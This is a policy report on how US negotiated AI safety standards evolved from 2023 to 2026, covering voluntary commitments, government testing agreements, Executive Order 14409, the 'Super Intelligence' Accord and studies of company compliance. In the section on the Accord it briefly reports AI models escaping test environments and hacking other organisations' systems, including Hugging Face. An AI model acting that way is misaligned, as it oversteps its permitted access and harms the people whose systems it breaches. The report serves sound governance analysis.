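# Making negotiated AI safety standards public and enforceable

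## What negotiated AI safety standards are and where they began

A negotiated AI safety standard is a set of safety requirements that a government negotiates with the companies they apply to. These companies, called developers, train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and decide when to release them. The requirements mostly cover what a developer does around a release, such as testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, securing the model's files, and reporting the test results. The United States has relied mainly on such negotiations since 2023 because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Most of the resulting standards are voluntary, and some have never been made public.

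### The basic terms

A standard, in the ordinary sense, is a written description of what a product or practice must be like, precise enough that someone can check the product or practice against it. It has no legal force of its own. A voluntary commitment is a promise that the law does not require a developer to make and that is not legally binding by itself. A requirement is binding when it creates a legal duty, rather than only a moral or political expectation. It is enforceable when someone also has the power and the evidence to impose a consequence for a breach. For example, an agency that may fine developers for skipping a test can do little to enforce that requirement if it has no way of learning that a developer skipped it.

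A requirement is public when anyone can read its text. A government can therefore make its testing rules public while keeping every test report secret. A requirement is auditable when an outside examiner, given access, could determine whether the developer meets it. A promise to publish a particular document by a particular date is easy to audit, but a promise to "prioritize research on societal risks" is hard to audit because almost any research budget would satisfy it.

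Publishing an agreement does not make it enforceable. The White House published its 2023 agreement with AI companies in full, but no official could penalise a company for ignoring it. Enforceable agreements can also be confidential. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal panel that screens foreign takeovers for security risks, negotiates conditions with buyers, generally keeps them confidential, and can fine a company that breaks them. The closest example in AI is from January 2024, when the Biden administration moved to require developers to report safety tests under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, as Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). The reports were legally required but went to officials, not the public. President Trump rescinded the underlying executive order a year later.

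### Why governments negotiate

Developers know things about their models that no agency can find out alone. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the announcement of the first White House commitments line by line. Tim Fist pointed out that the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model. Caleb Withers added that nobody had a straightforward way to identify the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. An agency that wrote its rules alone would have had to guess what to measure, and it would have had no model to test before release, when only the developer has a copy.

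Statutes also take a long time to pass. The Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) described the commitments as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for legislation. Three years later, in July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed only a proposed bill and a discussion draft as federal plans for testing frontier models.

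Companies want rules they can predict, preferably from one government. When OpenAI agreed to federal testing in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level" (quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* read Altman's remark as a criticism of the bill, and noted that violating the bill would bring penalties, while violating a voluntary memorandum would not. Companies like OpenAI probably want rules that are both predictable and lighter, though it is hard to tell from outside.

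### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024.

The White House published the text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It contains eight promises under three headings. Under safety, companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, and to use independent experts for part of the work. The testing was to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, bias, and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to work towards sharing information on risks with each other and with governments.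 Under security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by limiting access to staff who need it and watching for insider threats. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under trust, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

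The commitments were narrower than the headlines suggested. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fist observed that a company could release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without those promises applying to it. The text also gave no way to measure overall power. Companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, but the text doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a signatory could argue that a European or Californian law had already ended its commitments.

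A company that broke its commitments faced no penalty, though it risked bad press and the administration's displeasure. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but the Associated Press noted that they lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Fist welcomed the commitments but wanted a way for companies to prove they had met them. His colleague Paul Scharre saw a "gaping hole" in the commitment to release model weights only when intended and after considering security. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that week, and an uncensored variant was online within a day. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, cited history in doubting that technology companies would keep a voluntary pledge.

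The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When the second group of companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The best case for the 2023 text is that it took effect immediately, covered nearly every company that mattered at the time, and was meant to be temporary.

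### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations from several countries had agreed to the next round, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most of the large American developers signed, including xAI, which had not joined the White House list. So did Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

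The main promise was to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. A safety framework is a developer's own document explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which lists what a framework must contain. The developer sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explains how it chose them. It also explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

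This text was better drafted than its predecessor in at least two ways. It covered models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them, which closed the gap Fist had found. It also stipulated that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", an early attempt to make a promise auditable. But the developer chose the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests and judged the result, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It could revise its approach later if it published its reasons. The developer also decided when to apply the exceptions to the transparency clause, which covered anything that would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

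As in 2023, the text was public and there was no legal penalty for breaking the commitment. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led a scientific report for the summit, told Tech Monitor that the commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". When a reporter asked Britain's technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

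### The testing agreements with CAISI

In both of these rounds, the companies described what they would do and governments trusted them to do it. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced more practical agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute was a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Each company had signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

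The agreements gave the government access to unreleased models, but their full texts were not publicly available, as Haven noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024). The press release did not specify an enforcement mechanism, a consequence for a company that disregarded the results, or what kind of finding would call for action. Based on the published information, the institute could have warned a company of a serious danger and the company could have released the model the next day. Haven also gave sound reasons for the secrecy: a government that handles unreleased models has to protect trade secrets and information useful to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later identified two shortcomings: the agreements did not provide for public transparency on testing, and they did not include all the frontier companies.

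In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which put more emphasis on security and competitiveness but continued the testing. That September CAISI reported that it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security flaws in their systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the two companies' blogs for the details, so the public learned about the government's findings from the companies the government had examined.

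On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of the arrangement. Developers hand over models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not yet released.

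The expansion eased one of the two shortcomings, since five leading developers now had agreements, though Meta was not among those CAISI named. Transparency changed little. NIST described the agreements but did not publish them, gave no results from the 40 evaluations, and mentioned no penalty; the stated aim was "voluntary product improvements". Rozen reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the Commerce Department's page about the announcement was gone six days later, and that neither the department nor the White House responded to questions. NIST's own copy is still online. CAISI does publish assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, but it can test those models without the developers' permission because anyone can download them.

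Some secrecy in testing is hard to avoid. CAISI also signs cooperative research agreements, under which a company and the government develop something together. One with the data company Scale AI produced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful ends. Scale kept the questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests, its policy head said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold test questions, but not the terms on which a company submits to the test.

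On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although NIST's website still lists work under both names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations in the centre's mandate, but no power to compel anyone. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026), and that a White House office had asked its officials to report to it informally (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Some publication continues, as NIST is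 taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps a user with a dangerous task. The guide covers methods and does not report how particular American models performed.

### From a promise to an enforceable rule

Turning a memorandum of this kind into a rule that the public can read and a court can apply takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to read the current arrangements closely. The United States has two. The review framework, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is an unpublished scheme for government access to models before release. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The next step is to check whether companies have kept earlier promises, because a law adds little if they reliably do. If they do not, the parties have to negotiate new terms, and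 those terms will depend partly on who negotiates them. Drafters then have to write requirements that an outsider can check and decide which parts to publish. A statute, regulation or contract can make the terms binding; without one, the government can only pressure companies to comply. Auditors need enough access and independence to find a breach. Finally, Congress has to choose among rival proposals for a federal standard, which differ on nearly all of these points.

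## What the two American arrangements of 2026 require

Four questions cover most of what a safety agreement demands: what act it requires and of whom, whether the public can read the text, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The order matters because no one can check compliance if the text is vague about the required act, or punish a breach before someone has found it.

Much of what an agreement requires depends on its verbs and their subjects. In American legal drafting, "shall" usually marks a duty, "may" gives permission, and "intend" or "commit" records a promise. "Agencies shall design a framework" puts a duty only on agencies, even if the framework is all about companies. To judge whether an agreement is public, a reader also has to find whatever the text depends on, because a published agreement can rely on a secret test or an unpublished annex.

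To check compliance, a named examiner needs access, and someone outside the company has to see the findings if the public is to benefit from them. An agreement may provide for a fine, a lawsuit, or something milder, such as the loss of a government contract, if the company breaches it. If it specifies no consequence, other laws may still apply.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed this order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published the full text three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power, as the Defense Production Act did for the safety reports the Biden administration required. Trump's order cites no statute that would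 let officials compel a developer to do anything.

Much of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening government systems. The Treasury must also form a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws "in voluntary collaboration". Other officials must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. This focus on defence helps explain the design of section 3, on frontier models, which is meant partly to test models that are good at hacking and partly to let defenders use them before attackers can.

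Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tests for comparing models, and this one measures cyber capabilities. Officials also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. It isn't quite clear whether that means setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both.

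Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning the threshold. The designation also depends only on cyber skills. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered, though CAISI might still test it under its separate agreements.

Section 3(b) is the origin of the review framework. The three departments must design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" do three things:

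- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The wording is "shall" for the departments but only "would be able to" for developers, so a developer that never contacts the government breaks no rule.

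The 30 days of government access run up to a covered model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described them as a month of "pre-publication access". Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government's access could start on 1 September at the earliest, but it could also start as late as 30 September, because the text says "up to" 30 days and sets no minimum. The developer chooses the release date, so it also decides when the period ends.

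An earlier draft of the order asked developers for 90 days instead of 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the cut "the AI industry's latest victory". Evaluators did lose time they might have used, since some tests of a model's capabilities take weeks to build and run. But developers can decline the 30-day request, and they could have declined the 90-day one too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order, according to Newsday. So did Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, though he complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

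Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may "be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing a model. An official therefore could not cite section 3 as authority for holding back a release. The clause limits only what officials can draw from that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5(a) preserves any powers agencies already have under other statutes.

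Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity by any party". Presidents put nearly the same sentence at the end of most executive orders, so it doesn't show any particular attitude to AI. But it means a citizen cannot sue under the order to make the NSA assess a model. A developer cannot sue under it if officials keep access for longer than 30 days, and a bank cannot use it to challenge its exclusion from the trusted partners. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but a developer whose secrets leaked would have to seek a remedy under another law.

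Only section 4 mentions prosecution. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and it does not list skipping the review among the offences.

Much of what a developer or a worried citizen would want to know is missing from the order:

- **Access.** The text does not specify whether officials get the model's weights or only the ability to send it questions, or whether the developer must switch off safeguards, as developers often do for CAISI.
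- **Bad results.** No step comes between an alarming finding and the planned release. Officials may warn the developer, and the developer may go ahead.
- **Trusted partners.** The order contains no criteria for choosing them, although early access to a model that finds software flaws is worth a good deal to a bank or a security company.
- **Internal use.** The access period depends on a planned release. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own staff would have no release date to count back from.
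- **Later versions.** It is unclear whether an updated model needs a new assessment.

The review framework may answer some of these points, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish it. That same day, three days after the deadline, the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about the rules.

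### The text of the Accord

The Accord grew out of a summer of incident reports from AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Several company leaders were calling for slower development. Trump met them at the White House on 29 September 2026, and together they signed the Accord, a short document.

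Reports give the signed document two names. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI that quotes the text at length, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). Trump published it on Truth Social as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the title that Hiscott and Hendrycks use in *AISN #83* (2026). The terms match in all these accounts, so they describe the same document. "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is probably the heading on the page, and "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" the name the White House prefers.

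Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the agreement a one-page pact. Mascellino counted two pages, but one of them holds only signatures, so the terms fill one page.

Six companies signed. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company; Sam Altman was giving a keynote at its developer conference that day. *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) calls xAI "SpaceXAI". Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Trump also signed, but the text assigns all four layers of "controls and audits" to the companies.

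**Internal controls.** During training and deployment, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, which means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This last promise is the firmest in the document because it concerns a result. If a company's model breaks into a hospital's network, outsiders can see the failure without reading internal reports. Duball's quotation of the promise mistakenly has "intended" instead of "unintended", which reverses its meaning.

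Each company gives an internal oversight team the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that someone fixes any problems. The reported terms don't specify how large the team should be, whom it reports to day to day, or whether it can delay a release.

Each company engages an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. Because the company itself decides what is intended, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak set of controls was working as designed. The likely quality of these audits also depends on the auditor's access and independence, which the terms leave largely open.

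Under the Accord, an independent committee of each company's directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. This makes named people responsible and creates records that a court could later demand in a lawsuit. The Accord is meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but none of its reported terms requires a company to publish an audit or send one to the government.

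Large companies already organise their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee. That makes the plan easy for a board to understand and quick to set up. The main difference is that accountants and auditors work to accounting standards the company did not write, and a listed American company must by law publish the auditor's opinion.

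Beyond the four layers, the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They also accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. On this point the Accord improves on the 2023 commitments, because a signatory can't argue that a new law has ended its promise. But the sentence about codifying includes no date and doesn't identify who will propose a law.

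### Why the Accord took this form

The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". Mascellino noted that it adds no regulatory requirements, and Duball noted that nobody announced a mechanism for enforcing it. Neither the companies nor the White House named a penalty for breaking it.

Trump expected competition and self-interest to enforce the voluntary accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're really going to be policing each other," and reports that he added that the companies were at stake if something went wrong. Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but regular meetings are no substitute for inspections, and a company would usually learn of a competitor's broken controls only after an incident, like everyone else.

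He also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. This is partly true, but CAISI's evaluations show that government testers can examine a model when the developer lets them. Trump suggested that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would catch those responsible when models did harm. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

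*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the document "a statement of principles" that "sets forth expectations". He told reporters that progress in AI had made the proposals in an earlier House task force report obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach. The pace of AI progress is probably the best argument for a statement of principles. Six companies can quickly rewrite a page of commitments, while a statute that took two years to pass might describe models nobody uses any more. But this is a better argument for keeping technical details out of a statute than for having no statute, because Congress could require an audit and leave the test methods to an agency.

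The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Zuckerberg, who said the company leaders had drafted the principles, told reporters that "this is a start." Amodei also called it a start and said that ways to address the risks were still under discussion. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought he was treating the job as done.

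Critics thought the companies had kept too much control. Wheeler (2026) argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording supports this, since every layer depends on controls that each company designs. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

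A company that breaks the Accord may still be legally liable for what its models do. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs relied on a Californian computer-fraud statute, according to Duball, and would not have needed the Accord to bring their case. The Accord doesn't protect a company from such claims, and it doesn't obviously add to them.

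The answers for the two arrangements, as signed, look like this:

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| What act, and of whom? | Officials must create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. Developers may offer access to covered models for up to 30 days. | Six companies promise internal controls, an oversight team, an external auditor and a board committee. |
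| Can the public read the text? | The order, yes. The benchmark and the review framework, no. | Yes. |
| Who checks? | The NSA director decides which models are covered. Nobody has the job of checking that developers take part. | The company's own team, an auditor it engages and a committee of its board. |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing. A developer that stays away breaks no rule. | No stated penalty. The president considers it "morally binding". |

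### Developments up to December 2026

The Accord is separate from the executive order on the term "super intelligence", which Trump signed on the same day and which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers. The order instructs federal agencies, so the new term has more legal force than the Accord's safety commitments. Trump also called on Congress to write the term into law, as Basu reported, but he did not support legislation on safety.

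Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the Accord legal force. That would be a large change of policy, and the report may be based only on the sentence about codifying the steps "over time". The day after the signing, Duball wrote that the president still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. By early December neither Congress nor any agency had made the four layers compulsory.

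Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This gives companies senior officials to answer to, but it gives those officials no new power over companies, because that would take a statute.

The most concrete step came in December, when the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the 31st and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported on the 6th in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The September text appears to have left the timing open, so a company could have delayed its audit indefinitely without clearly breaking its word. Now that there is a deadline, anyone can check whether a company has met it,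 if the companies name the firms they hire. The January standards could matter more, because if all six companies adopt the same ones, auditors will be able to judge each company against more than its own intentions. A company that misses a date will still have broken only a promise, and the White House will have to decide whether to respond.

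## Whether companies keep voluntary safety promises

A government deciding whether to leave a requirement voluntary can use existing evidence, without waiting to see whether the Accord's signatories hire their auditors on time. Researchers have scored AI companies on the promises they made in 2023 and 2024, and economists have spent decades studying similar promises in the chemical industry. The AI studies cover what companies did after they promised but can't show what they would have done anyway, so a high score doesn't prove that a promise changed anything.

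### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

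The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that followed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the first group's score reflects what those companies would have done without signing.

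The results for single indicators vary even more:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
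| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the higher figure isn't possible if only five companies scored and none got full marks. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34.4%. This low score is odd, because a company gains nothing by keeping such a reward secret. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is partly an artefact of the scoring, because half the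 companies made no such models and got the points automatically.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. Some of the points were also generous. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The 53% is best read as the share of commitments that companies could publicly show they had met. Nobody can tell whether companies kept the rest, because the White House created no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest a simple remedy in which each company reports after six months on what it did about each promise.

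### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework, so anyone can check whether they did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve that had. Six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They faced no consequence beyond being publicly named.

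Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management group SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall seems to come from what companies chose to promise. G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework, so that ranking deserves some caution.

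These scores measure how much companies promised, and a company with a weak framework could still be following it fully. The scores also show how hard it would be to detect a broken promise. Under the Seoul text, companies were to set thresholds that someone could assess, yet all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

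Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had weakened its framework. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. In the August version, it dropped the commitment to outside testing, said only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, without publishing the test results it had promised. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed the thresholds because its own model had exceeded them.

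The newest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The grades therefore partly measure agreement with the institute. Its researchers' records of changes to company policies are more useful here than the grades.

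### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In April Fortune (2025) compared the omission with the wording of Google's promises. Under the Seoul commitments, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google would not tell reporters whether it had submitted the model to American or British government testers.

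Google published its first safety report almost a month after the public got access to the model, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. On 28 April, Google added a mention of outside testers but didn't name them. PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before release and explicitly violated its promise to explain the role of governments.

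That August, British lawmakers took up the complaint and accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. But it had told Time magazine that the institute got no access before release.

Google had a fair defence on the timing. The White House text promised reports on significant new models but set no date, so a report published a month late arguably still kept the promise. Its refusal to answer reporters in April is harder to defend, because the Seoul text lets a company leave governments out but requires it to say so. Google named the British institute in August, which arguably repaired the breach. Each side read the text in its own favour, nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and it faded.

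### Promises that companies took back

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that language.

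Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong case that risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, without help from governments and competitors. Semafor quoted an executive telling Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

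In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions of the company's safety policy. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers had thought the commitment to pause was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. In the new version, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. The strongest security standards became recommendations for the whole industry.

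Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it after looking more closely, mainly because the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals let outsiders see more of what the company is doing. They minded losing the pause less than others did, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also thought the old rule gave a company a reason not to notice when its model crossed a threshold, since it would then have to stop. But they worried that others would use the change as an excuse. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

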